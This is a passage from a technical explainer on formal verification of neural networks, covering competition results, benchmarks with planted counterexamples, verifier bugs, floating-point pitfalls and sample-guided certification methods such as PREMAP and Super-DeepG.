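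The sampling stage's contribution is unknown because Khedr and colleagues did not test it separately, although they measured the effect of other parts of PEREGRiNN by changing them one at a time. They also switched off nnenum's own search for counterexamples, which may have put nnenum at a disadvantage.

Uniform sampling is probably a weak filter for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose that the margin is affine on the box, each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$, and every pixel has a weight of the same size $a$, some positive and some negative. The worst point in the box lowers the margin by $784\,\epsilon a$. At a random point, the effects of the pixels mostly cancel, and the typical change is about

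$$\epsilon a\sqrt{784/3} \approx 16\,\epsilon a,$$

or one forty-eighth of the worst case. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a random point lowers the margin by even half as much as the worst one is less than $10^{-42}$. A gradient attack moves every pixel in the harmful direction at once, so on this margin it goes straight to the worst point. Real networks are not affine over the whole box, but a similar cancellation can occur whenever many inputs each have a small effect.

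Some attacks also catch more unsafe candidates than others. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) compares a new attack for CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, with FGSM, a simple attack that takes a single gradient step. Within the first 50 rounds of the verifier's search, the new attack refuted 60.3% more problems than FGSM. In the 100-candidate example, catching 60% more candidates, 32 instead of 20, would save 1,200 seconds of verification. The stronger attack would be worth using if it added less than 12 seconds per candidate.

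### The 2025 competition

Each problem in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, a tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or refutation, earned nothing for an undecided problem, and lost 150 points for each incorrect result.

To settle disputes, the organisers ignored the output listed in the tool's file and ran the submitted counterexample through onnxruntime, a standard program that executes neural networks. Because of the hardware differences, they scored the competition twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly and then allowing a tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

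The main track had 2,699 problems. These are the results with the tolerance:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect | Undecided or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 124 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,370 | 1,055 | 17 | 257 |
| PyRAT | 1,072 | 1,018 | 2 | 607 |
| CORA | 908 | 946 | 20 | 825 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 | 1,103 |
| NNV | 728 | 354 | 19 | 1,598 |
| SobolBox | 740 | 317 | 437 | 1,205 |

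About 42% of the problems that α,β-CROWN settled were unsafe, close to the 40% in the example, but the share varied widely between benchmarks, the sets of related problems that make up the competition. The share was 60% on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. On NN4Sys, which covers networks used in databases and video streaming, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 problems safe, so a filter would only have added time. A tester can run the filter on the first few dozen candidates and drop it if it rejects too few.

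SobolBox, which relies on testing alone, had by far the most incorrect results. The organisers counted only 55 with the exact check, and all 382 additional errors came from safeNLP. The exact count was clearly too low, because the organisers credited SobolBox with 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 647 refutations on the same 1,080 problems, so at least 362 problems counted as both proved and refuted.

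Under the scoring rules, a tool that treated the filter as a verifier and declared all 64 survivors in the earlier example safe would earn 600 points for the 60 safe ones and lose 600 for the four unsafe ones. Its net score would be zero, the same as if it had answered "undecided" every time.

SobolBox worked well as a filter on problems with few inputs. On the benchmarks with at most six inputs, it found counterexamples for 77 of the 83 problems that α,β-CROWN refuted. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, it found them for 215 of 647. It did better on a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, with 15 of 23. Those networks have at least 400 inputs, but many of the properties allow only 2 to 16 of them to vary. Pure sampling, without SobolBox's optimisation step, would probably have found fewer counterexamples.

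### Candidates that have learned the test

The filter in the example caught nine out of ten unsafe candidates. It may catch far fewer if developers have trained or chosen the candidates to pass the same tests.

If the pocket in the earlier one-dimensional network is centred at 0.501 instead of 0.505, the grid test at 0.50 returns a margin of $-0.5$ and the network fails. Retraining it with a penalty for failures on the 101 grid points could remove the pocket, but it could also just move the pocket back to 0.505, between two grid points. The network would then pass all 101 tests with as much of the region unsafe as before.

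Selection can have a similar effect without any retraining. Suppose a developer has 1,000 networks, each unsafe on 1.5% of the region, and tests each one on 300 random points. For a single network chosen in advance, 300 safe results would show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the region is unsafe. Each network passes with probability $0.985^{300}$, or about 1.1%, so about 11 of them pass by luck. If the developer keeps those 11 and concludes that each is unsafe on at most 1% of the region, the conclusion is wrong for all of them.

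For a fixed list of $K$ networks, the developer can correct for this by using the weaker bound

$$p \le \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{N},$$

which holds for all of them at once with confidence $1-\delta$. With 1,000 networks, 300 points and 95% confidence, the limit is 3.3% instead of 1%. This correction does not work if the test points were used in training, because the developer did not fix the networks before drawing the points.

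The competition's ml4acopf benchmark, which is about electricity grids, contains candidates chosen to pass an attack. Its designers adjusted the size of the input changes and the allowed error according to whether PGD could easily find a counterexample. The resulting 69 problems withstand the designers' simple version of PGD, run with a fixed random seed. Even so, α,β-CROWN refuted 5 of them, proved 58 and left 6 undecided.

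The developers of safeNLP used PGD during training to search for failures inside the boxes of inputs that the competition problems came from, but 647 of the 1,080 boxes still contained a counterexample. This result shows that training against an attack is poor evidence of safety. It does not isolate the effect of selection, because many of the 647 might also have failed a PGD test at the end of training.

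Filtering can also make verifiers harder to test. The designers of a benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers, because a tool that wrongly answers "proved" is caught only on unsafe problems. The designers of the CIFAR-100 image benchmark deliberately kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total. NNV had 19 incorrect results on that benchmark when scored with the tolerance.

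### Fresh points and stronger attacks

The original bound is valid again if the developer freezes the network and then draws random points that played no part in training or selection. Each of the 11 lucky networks has a 1.1% chance of passing another 300 tests, so there is an 89% chance that all 11 fail at least one test.

If a network fails and the developer retrains it, the next version needs new test points. The developer also has to allow for having several chances to pass, which raises the limit on the unsafe fraction relatively little. With up to ten rounds and a total error probability of 0.1%, each round can use 0.01%. A run of 10,000 safe draws then gives a limit of 0.092%, compared with 0.069% for a single round.

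Developers can also keep one attack out of training and use it only at the end. It should differ from the training attack in more than its random seed, for example by using a different loss function, more starting points or another search method. The vision transformer benchmark filtered its problems with a strong version of PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. None of the three tools that solved problems in the benchmark refuted any of the remaining 200. But α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of them, so the other 75 may include unsafe ones. Passing a new attack also puts no limit on the unsafe fraction of the region, because an attack does not draw points from it at random, and even a strong attack can miss counterexamples.

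A sound certificate needs none of these precautions, because it remains valid even if the developers trained the network specifically to pass the verifier.

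## Checking attacks and verifiers on networks with known unsafe inputs

A sound method can still issue a false certificate if its implementation has a bug, and the error can go unnoticed if nobody knows of a counterexample in the region.

In the 2023 verification competition, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of problems about vision transformers, and no participating tool refuted any of them. Marabou, a competing verifier, reported that it had proved them all, but its proofs turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch errors of this kind. They planted the counterexamples, so they know that a region is unsafe even when no attack finds a counterexample there.

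### How to hide a counterexample

SoundnessBench has 26 small networks that sort inputs into two classes. Each input consists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, depending on the network. Zhou and colleagues trained each network on 20 random points with random labels, and drew a box around each point by letting every number change by up to 0.2 in some networks and 0.5 in others. In ten of the boxes, they tried to make the network misclassify a randomly chosen point near a corner. They did not do this in the other ten boxes, so that developers could not assume that every problem was unsafe.

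The training minimises the sum of two losses:

- The first loss pushes the wrong class's score at the planted point above the correct class's score, but stops pushing once the lead reaches 0.01. An ordinary classification loss would keep widening the lead, which makes the counterexample easier to find.
- The second loss is adversarial training on all 20 boxes. PGD searches each box for points that the network gets wrong, and the network learns to classify them correctly.

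The two losses conflict because the second pushes the network to be safe on the whole box, while the first pushes it to stay unsafe at one point in the box. A network trained to resist the latest attack points also tended to fail again on earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the attack points from the last 300 rounds together. In a comparison on four settings, no counterexample stayed hidden when they used only the latest points. Without the limit on the lead, at most 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it.

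After training, they attacked every box again, much harder. They ran PGD from 1,000 random starts with 5,000 steps each, and then AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. All 260 planted points were real counterexamples, but neither attack found a counterexample in 206 of the boxes.

In the ten-input example earlier, PGD failed because the margin was flat almost everywhere. Here, the network has learned to be safe at the places where PGD tends to end up. The remaining counterexamples lie extremely close to safe points. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each planted point to the nearest correctly classified point they could find, in two of the networks:

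| Network | Inputs | Allowed change per input | Mean distance to a safe point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with average pooling | 25 | 0.5 | 0.00026 |
| Vision transformer | 75 | 0.2 | 0.00073 |

If a pocket in the transformer extended no further than 0.00073 in any direction, it would fill less than $10^{-182}$ of its box. The pockets may extend further in some directions, because the measurement gives only the distance to the nearest edge. Testing the corners of the box would not reliably find the pockets either, even if the network had few enough inputs to try every corner. In the transformer's boxes, a planted point can be up to 0.004 from the nearest corner, over five times the mean distance to a safe point.

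### False proofs by leading verifiers

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per box. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits the problem at the network's units and one that splits the input box. They also ran the versions of Marabou from the 2023 and 2024 competitions. These are the false proofs on the 206 unsafe boxes, converted from the percentages in the paper:

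| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting units | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input box | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting units | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input box | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | Vision transformers, one tanh network |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | None |

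The last two tools could not process the 20 transformer boxes. The paper's appendix gives somewhat different rates for the pooling networks in repeat runs, so the counts are approximate.

The verifiers rarely found the planted counterexamples. With unit splitting, α,β-CROWN refuted about 10 of the 206 boxes, and PyRAT refuted none of the 186 it could process. The main results average the rates for each type of network, and the highest average is 65%, for α,β-CROWN on sigmoid networks. But that average covers only two networks, one with a single planted counterexample and one with ten, and α,β-CROWN refuted four of those eleven boxes.

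Marabou 2023 reported proofs for all the vision transformer boxes without planted points, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of them. Without the unsafe boxes to reveal its false proofs, Marabou 2023 would have looked like by far the best verifier for transformers.

The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, a step that replaces each small window of values with its average. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and gave no warning when it didn't. If a window two values wide moves one value at a time, it averages overlapping pairs, so bounds computed for separate pairs may not hold. The library's developers fixed the bug with the help of Zhou and colleagues' test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Comparing the two verifiers' answers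 might never have revealed the bug, because they shared the faulty code.

Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from its interaction with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is still unknown.

A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still have a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. In one experiment, the verifiers discarded a random share of the new subproblems in branch and bound. The first false proof appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%, depending on the network, so a verifier that skipped a third of them would have passed. In another, they shrank the input box and the bounds on the inner layers, and the first false proof appeared at a reduction of 26% to 50%. The benchmark's input boxes are probably so hard to verify that a mildly faulty verifier runs out of time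 before it reaches a verdict.

SoundnessBench shows that a trained network can have counterexamples that strong attacks miss. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such networks, because its networks are small, their data are random, and Zhou and colleagues planted every counterexample on purpose. Better attacks may find some of the 206 points, and the researchers suggest retraining the networks against any new attack that does.

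### Tests with a known answer in both directions

A verifier can also be wrong about a safe region, and SoundnessBench cannot detect this because nobody knows whether its other boxes are safe. Kaulen and colleagues describe SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester. It has 50 unsafe problems and 50 safe ones, and each encodes a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C". The inputs run from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For a counterexample, the network's first output must reach 1, which means the formula is true, and its second output must be zero or below, which happens only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

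The region is therefore unsafe if and only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. Each counterexample is a single corner of the cube and has no volume, so uniform random sampling has zero probability of hitting one. The benchmark's formulas have up to 100 variables, which gives up to $2^{100}$ corners to try.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, concentrate on regions that are safe but hard to certify. They tested five verifiers on 225 problems, most of which have a short mathematical proof of safety. One construction uses pairs of units that can never both be off. For a single input between $-1$ and 1, such a pair gives the margin

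$$h(x) = \max\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(0.1 - x)\big).$$

The two expressions inside the ReLUs always add up to 0.2, so the larger one is at least 0.1 and the whole interval is safe. A verifier that treats the units separately cannot rule out that both are zero, so it must split the problem to prove that the margin is positive. On 14 problems built from many such pairs, PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

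Another construction tests the verifiers' numerical accuracy. An exact solver computes the smallest change to the input that makes another class score as high as the correct one. Troxell and colleagues then set the box's half-width to 0.999 times that change, so the region is barely safe. Several verifiers reported such regions as unsafe. The researchers attribute many of these wrong verdicts mainly to numerical tolerances, the small constraint violations that a solver ignores. When the true margin is tiny, a solver may treat it as zero and report a counterexample that does not exist. On the 31 problems of this type, the five verifiers gave between 19 and 27 correct answers each, and the rest were timeouts, errors or wrong verdicts.

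Troxell and colleagues also made the box slightly larger than the critical change, so that the region was unsafe. One popular verifier, which they do not name, issued false proofs because it mishandled conditions joined by "or", such as "class 2 or class 3 beats the correct class". The developers have since fixed the bug.

Some of the benchmark's labels are less certain than others. The critical change comes from a numerical solver, so a region at 0.999 times that value is safe only if the solver is accurate to within 0.1%. To check that the 22 problems about polynomial networks were safe, the researchers ran an optimiser from 50 random starting points in each box and kept a problem if the optimiser found no point where the margin was close to zero. This check is an attack, so it could miss a counterexample, as PGD can. If a verifier refuted one of these problems, the label might be wrong.

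### Exact arithmetic and deployed arithmetic

A bug-free verifier can still be wrong about a deployed network, because the deployed network rounds its results. Rounding makes the output depend on the precision and the order of additions, and that order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

Suppose that part of a network computes the safety margin

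$$h = (1 + 1 + 2^{53} - 2^{53}) - 1.$$

The exact value is 1, which is safe. In double precision, the numbers just above $2^{53}$ are spaced 2 apart. A computer that works from left to right gets 2, then $2^{53} + 2$, then 2 again, and then $h = 1$. If it instead starts by adding a 1 to $2^{53}$, the result is $2^{53} + 1$, which rounds back to $2^{53}$. The second 1 is lost the same way, so the bracket comes to 0 and $h = -1$.

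A verifier that uses interval arithmetic from left to right computes 1 as both the lower and upper bound on $h$, because none of its steps needs rounding. Its proof is correct for the network in exact arithmetic but wrong for a machine that adds in the other order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods have this weakness whenever the order of additions can vary, and that more advanced methods based on linear bounds have it too.

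They also showed that the difference can be large. Their manipulated networks are copies of a handwritten-digit classifier with a few extra units that detect the order in which numbers are added. On the same graphics processor with the same library, one version was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one at a time. All ten verifier configurations detected the danger in this version. Six of the ten missed it in a second version, which failed in one of the eight environments tested. All ten missed it in a third version, although its hidden behaviour did not appear in any of those environments.

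An attacker built these networks. Ordinary networks are unlikely to add 1 to $2^{53}$, and their rounding errors are usually small. The difference between exact and deployed arithmetic matters most when the certified margin is close to zero, or when the network's supplier has a reason to deceive the verifier.

One remedy is to fix the precision and the order of operations in the deployed system, and to make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is then sound for the deployed network. They suspect that when the order can vary, finding the order that gives the lowest output is NP-hard. Another remedy is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* applies this to networks written in C, and concludes that it is possible in principle but beyond current tools for networks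 of realistic size.

### What the specification leaves out

Even a correct proof about the deployed network covers only the property that somebody wrote down. For image classifiers, this is usually that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by a small amount. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness, that users can easily mistake this for a stronger guarantee than it is. A classifier that gives every image the same label would pass however much the pixels changed, although most of its answers would be wrong.

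Researchers know the correct label of a test image, so the property can require the network to give that label. When the network is in use, nobody knows the correct label, and a certificate can only show that nearby images get the same answer. Cullen and colleagues point out that an image can have such a certificate even if an attacker has already altered it, in which case the network misclassifies both the image and everything nearby. Certificates can even help attackers who have access to them, because they don't need to search certified regions.

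Many harmful changes also lie outside the box. Shifting a photograph by one pixel hardly changes what a person sees, but a pixel at the edge of a dark object may go from black to white, a change of 255 brightness steps. A certificate for changes of up to 8 steps per pixel doesn't cover such a shift. Cullen and colleagues say the usual certificates are unlikely to cover attacks that rotate or shift an image.

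The gap between the property and the harm is even larger in the safeNLP benchmark. One of its classifiers is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. To make each region, the developers automatically reworded a sentence, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box, but a user may choose a wording that falls outside it. The proof also does not cover the chatbot's reply, which could be a lie even if the classifier recognised the question.

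A verifier cannot find a harm that its input file doesn't describe. Engineers have to look for such harms in other ways, such as testing the whole system in realistic conditions and asking people who know the application what could go wrong.

### Sampling after certification

Sampling therefore remains useful after a verifier has certified a region, because a single confirmed counterexample inside the region proves that something is wrong. As with the filter, the tester should run the points on the deployed system. To find the cause of a failure, the tester can check the point in three steps:

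1. Compare the point with the region in the verifier's input file. If it lies outside that region but inside the one the engineers meant, they wrote the specification incorrectly.
2. If it lies inside both, run the verifier's own copy of the network on it with much higher precision. If the margin is still clearly negative, the verifier has issued a false proof.
3. If the margin is positive at high precision and negative only in the deployed system, the two networks differ, for example because of rounding or a mistake in converting the file.

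A safe sample can also reveal an error in the verifier. Suppose the verifier has certified that the margin is at least 0.3 everywhere in the region, and a sample has a margin of 0.2. The sample is safe, but the certified bound is wrong by far more than rounding could normally explain. The same test works for values inside the network. A verifier based on bound propagation computes a range for every unit, and no sample in the region should produce a value outside that range. This check might have exposed the pooling bug even on a network with no planted counterexample.

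Some verifiers avoid part of the problem by writing each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Zhou and colleagues note that this method works only with particular verifiers, so researchers cannot use it to test most others.

A certificate may be false even if every sample agrees with it. PGD had already run for five million steps on each box that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly certified, without finding an unsafe input.

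## Using samples to choose where to certify

Samples can help a tester choose what to prove with a trustworthy verifier, without weakening the proof. The verifier may fail on a whole region but succeed on most of it, and there are usually many ways to divide the region and many valid bounds to choose from.

### Propose, then check

We can use samples to choose a region, a split or a direction, provided that a sound method then checks the choice without relying on the samples. Suppose we use the sampled points $S$ to choose a region $R(S)$, and the verifier certifies it only if it can prove that the margin is positive on all of $R(S)$. Any certificate is then correct, whatever $S$ was. A poor sample may lead us to choose a region that the verifier cannot certify, which wastes time, or one that is smaller than necessary.

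The one-dimensional network with a pocket between 0.503 and 0.507 returns 1 on all 101 grid tests, so a tester might first try to certify the whole interval from 0 to 1. The verifier cannot do this because of the pocket, and the tester loses some time. If the tester then tries the intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.51 to 1, no unit switches inside either one, so a verifier that uses linear bounds finds a margin of exactly 1 on both and certifies 99% of the original interval. Trying 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1 instead would have produced certificates that were just as correct but covered only 80%.

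A statistical method can suggest which boxes an exact verifier should check. Marzari and colleagues' program ε-ProVe labelled 252 boxes safe, but two of them contained unsafe points. An exact verifier given those 252 boxes would have proved 250 safe and rejected the other two.

Because the check does not depend on the samples, the tester can also reuse the same points as often as needed, which a purely statistical bound does not allow.

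### Mapping the safe part of a region

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, use samples to guide a program that maps which inputs lead to a given output. Mathematicians call this set of inputs the preimage of the output. If the given output is "safe", the preimage is the safe part of the region. (PREMAP counts a margin of exactly zero as safe.)

Computing the preimage exactly would mean going through the network's linear pieces, so PREMAP approximates it with non-overlapping polytopes. It can build an outer approximation, which contains all the safe inputs and possibly some unsafe ones, or an inner approximation, which contains only safe inputs and is therefore the one that certifies safety.

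The guarantee comes from the same linear bounds that ordinary verifiers use. For a part $P$ of the region, bound propagation gives a linear function that never lies above the margin:

$$a \cdot x + b \le h(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in P.$$

An ordinary verifier needs this function to be positive on all of $P$. PREMAP instead keeps the points of $P$ where $a \cdot x + b$ is at least zero. These points form a polytope and are all safe. When safety involves several conditions, such as one class scoring higher than each of the others, PREMAP uses one linear function per condition and keeps the points where every function is at least zero.

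In the paper's running example, a network receives a position in a 2 by 2 square and decides which of four parking lots it belongs to. Lot 1 is the quarter where both coordinates are at most 1. One of PREMAP's initial bounds for lot 1 is $0.33x_1 - x_2 + 0.63$. At (0.5, 0.5) this is positive (0.295), so the point satisfies the bound. At (0.5, 0.9) it is negative ($-0.105$), so PREMAP excludes that point even though it is also in lot 1. To recover such points, PREMAP splits the square and computes new bounds for each part. These bounds are usually tighter because the parts are smaller.

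### What the samples decide

PREMAP has to choose which part to split next. It draws $N$ random points in each part, runs the network on them, and estimates how much safe volume its polytope has missed:

$$\text{missed volume} \approx \text{volume of the part} \times \frac{\text{safe points} - \text{points in the polytope}}{N}.$$

Suppose one part has area 2, and of 1,000 points sampled there, 900 are safe and 800 are in the polytope. The estimated safe area outside the polytope is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. Another part has area 1, with 700 of 1,000 points safe and 300 in the polytope, so the estimate is 0.4. PREMAP splits the smaller part because more of the safe area there is still uncovered.

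It then chooses where to cut. For a network with few inputs, it tries halving the part along each input in turn, computes bounds for both halves, and uses the samples to estimate which cut gives the largest polytopes. Counting the points inside the polytopes works badly at the start, because the early bounds can be so loose that every polytope is empty and every cut scores zero. Zhang and colleagues use a smoothed count, which counts points that come close to satisfying the bounds as partly inside. On three control tasks, the smoothed count reduced the number of polytopes in the inner approximation by 43.6% on average and the running time by 51.0%, compared with an earlier version that used the plain volume. Both versions produce valid polytopes, so using the plain volume only makes the method slower.

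A 784-pixel image has too many inputs for PREMAP to try splitting on each one, because the calculations can exceed the memory of a graphics processor. For networks that take such images, PREMAP instead splits on a neuron, as branch and bound does. It runs the network on the samples once and picks the neuron that is on for closest to half of them.

PREMAP also uses samples to choose among valid bounds. If the input $z$ to a ReLU can be negative or positive, then $\alpha z \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. PREMAP adjusts $\alpha$ for each such unit to make the polytope as large as possible, using the samples to estimate its size.

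For example, let the margin be $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 0.5$, with $z$ between $-1$ and 1, so the safe part is where $z \ge 0.5$. With $\alpha = 1$ the lower bound is $z - 0.5$, and PREMAP finds exactly the safe part. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is $-0.5$ everywhere, and PREMAP finds nothing. Evenly spread samples favour $\alpha = 1$. If $z$ happened to be negative at every sample, the samples would favour $\alpha = 0$. The polytope would then be empty, which is useless but does not certify any unsafe input as safe.

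### Speed and coverage

Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP's inner approximation with an exact method on small networks. The aircraft task uses nine networks that advise pilots whether to climb or descend, and the figures are averages.

| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | Estimated share of the safe part that PREMAP found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 13 polytopes, 3,175 s | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s | 94.5% |
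| Aircraft | 131 polytopes, 6,363 s | 15 polytopes, 10.8 s | 90.8% |

The last column is an estimate from random points, because calculating the exact volumes takes a lot of computation. Any claim about how much of the region the polytopes cover depends on this estimate, but the proof that every point in them is safe does not.

The difference matters in one of the paper's handwritten-digit problems, where each pixel could change by up to 0.04. The verifier α,β-CROWN had not reached a verdict after 267 seconds. PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered 100% of the box, though Zhang and colleagues note that this figure holds only up to sampling error. Random points rarely come close to the worst corner of a box with 784 dimensions, one per pixel, so the polytopes could miss a corner that contains a counterexample. To prove the whole box safe, PREMAP would have to prove that the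 polytopes cover all of it, which it cannot do from samples.

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extended the method to convolutional networks, a common type of image network with many more nonlinear units, and added confidence intervals for the estimated volumes. Their program, PREMAP2, draws five times the usual number of points at the start, when sampling is easy. At each split it divides the points between the two parts and draws more if a part has too few.

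PREMAP2 was at least ten times as fast as PREMAP on control tasks. In a patch attack, an attacker can change a small area of an image in any way, as a sticker on a road sign might. Excluding trivial cases, PREMAP2 finished three times as many patch-attack problems as PREMAP within the time limit. Besides the new sampling, PREMAP2 uses tighter bounds, chooses neurons differently and skips some computationally intensive optimisation, so these results do not show how much the sampling contributed.

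PREMAP2's stopping test measures each polytope with the same points used to shape it, which can make the coverage look slightly better than it is. A tester who wants to report the coverage should measure it with fresh points.

### Fitting bounds to samples and correcting them

The usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, certify classifiers against such changes. They want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their method, Super-DeepG, is a faster version of the earlier DeepG.

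As an image rotates by an angle $\theta$, the value of each pixel follows some curve $v(\theta)$. A verifier that works with linear bounds needs one straight line below this curve and another above it. Super-DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

1. It samples $P$ angles and fits a line $A\theta + B$ that lies on or below all the sampled values and as close to them as possible on average. Between the samples, the line may still rise above the curve.
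2. It computes a proven Lipschitz constant $L$ for the gap $r(\theta) = v(\theta) - A\theta - B$.
3. It divides the range of angles, of width $w$, into $N$ equal intervals with midpoints $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_N$, and shifts the line by

$$\delta = \min_i r(\theta_i) - \frac{Lw}{2N}.$$

Every angle is within $w/2N$ of a midpoint, so the gap is never smaller than $\delta$. The shifted line $A\theta + B + \delta$ therefore stays on or below the curve at every angle. The upper line is constructed the same way, and CROWN then propagates both lines through the network.

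Poor samples can make the corrected bound looser. Suppose that a pixel's value is $(\theta - 0.5)^2$ for $\theta$ from 0 to 1, and let $N = 10$. If the method samples only the two ends, both values are 0.25 and the fitted line is flat at 0.25, far above the curve in the middle. The correction moves it down to $-0.0475$, just below the curve's minimum of 0. If the method samples only 0 and 0.5, the fitted line is $0.25 - 0.5\theta$, and the correction changes it to $0.1125 - 0.5\theta$. Both corrected lines are valid lower bounds, but the sloping one gives the verifier a looser bound because it lies 0.22 below the curve on average, compared with 0.13 for the flat one.

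The height of the fitted line doesn't affect the result. Raising $B$ shrinks every gap by the same amount, and the correction cancels the change. The samples therefore affect the result only through the slope, and a few points are often enough to find a good one.

This probably explains why Cohen and colleagues needed so few samples. They rotated handwritten digits by up to 30 degrees in either direction and certified the range in steps of 6 degrees. Sampling more than ten angles per step brought no major improvement. The method certified 86% of the images with either 1,000 angles or ten, but it took 1.14 seconds per image with 1,000 and 0.13 seconds with ten. With steps of half a degree, the number of samples made no difference. Fitting the line still helped, because relying on the correction alone made the bounds noticeably less precise.

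Splitting the range more finely helped much more than adding samples. With steps of 1 degree, Super-DeepG certified 98% of the images, which is every image the network classified correctly before rotation. It took 0.40 seconds per image, while DeepG took 211 seconds to certify the same share. Some of that difference is due to hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor.

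### A certified box of weights

In the work of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues on safe retraining, the region is a box of weight settings around a trained model. They want the largest box $T$ in which every network still meets an error limit $\delta$ on the old task:

$$\text{maximise the size of } T \quad \text{so that} \quad \text{error}(\theta) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } \theta \in T.$$

A larger box gives later training more room to change the weights. A box containing only the current weights is also valid if the current model meets the limit, but it allows no learning.

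To check a box, they run interval arithmetic on one test example at a time. The example itself is fixed, but after the first layer both the weights and the values they multiply can vary. Suppose that a weight lies within 0.1 of 2 and the incoming value within 0.5 of 3. The product of the midpoints is 6, and the method gives it a radius of

$$2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.35.$$

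The product therefore lies between 4.65 and 7.35. Its exact range is 4.75 to 7.35, so the limits are valid but slightly loose.

The method checks whether the lowest possible output score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. If it is, every network in the box classifies the example correctly. The share of examples that pass this check is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy of every network in the box on these examples. The worst accuracy of any network in the box may be higher than this limit, because different examples may fail at different weight settings, and a single network has only one setting.

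A gradient method searches for the box by widening the ranges of the weights, with a penalty that grows whenever the error goes over the limit. Accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, so the researchers replace it with the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The search can end with a box that slightly breaks the limit. They therefore run interval arithmetic once more on the finished box, using the actual accuracy, and only this final check determines what the box guarantees.

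In an experiment with two tasks, the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the new task appeared early in the search. Later boxes seemed to grow mainly in the weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the new task needed stayed almost fixed. The researchers therefore save boxes at intervals during the search, certify each one, and choose among them when they train on the next task.

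### Choosing which weights to leave free

A small amount of data from the next task can show which weights that task needs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use this data to score each weight's importance with a standard measure, either Fisher information or synaptic intelligence. They freeze the least important weights by giving them ranges of zero width, and widen the ranges of the rest.

They tested this on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into tasks of two digits each. After learning the second pair, the network had to choose among all four digits without knowing which task an image came from. When the box search did not select any weights, accuracy on the second task was only 0.20. With selection, it depended strongly on how many weights they froze. The table gives averages over 15 runs, with standard deviations:

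| Weights frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.18 |
| 70% | 0.53 ± 0.29 | 0.45 ± 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.67 ± 0.19 | 0.64 ± 0.26 |
| 82.5% | 0.73 ± 0.18 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
| 85% | 0.65 ± 0.19 | 0.67 ± 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.38 ± 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.07 ± 0.14 | 0.05 ± 0.12 |

The network cannot learn the new digits if too few weights are free to change, but if too many are free, each can probably vary only within a narrow range before the error on the first task risks exceeding its limit.

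Individual runs varied a lot, with one standard deviation around the best synaptic-intelligence result spanning 0.55 to 0.91. The average over 15 runs is more reliable. Its standard error is about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement from 0.20, although the paper gives no spread for the 0.20 figure. The exact optimum is much less certain, because the gap between 80% and 82.5% is well within the noise and the researchers picked the best of seven settings from these same runs.

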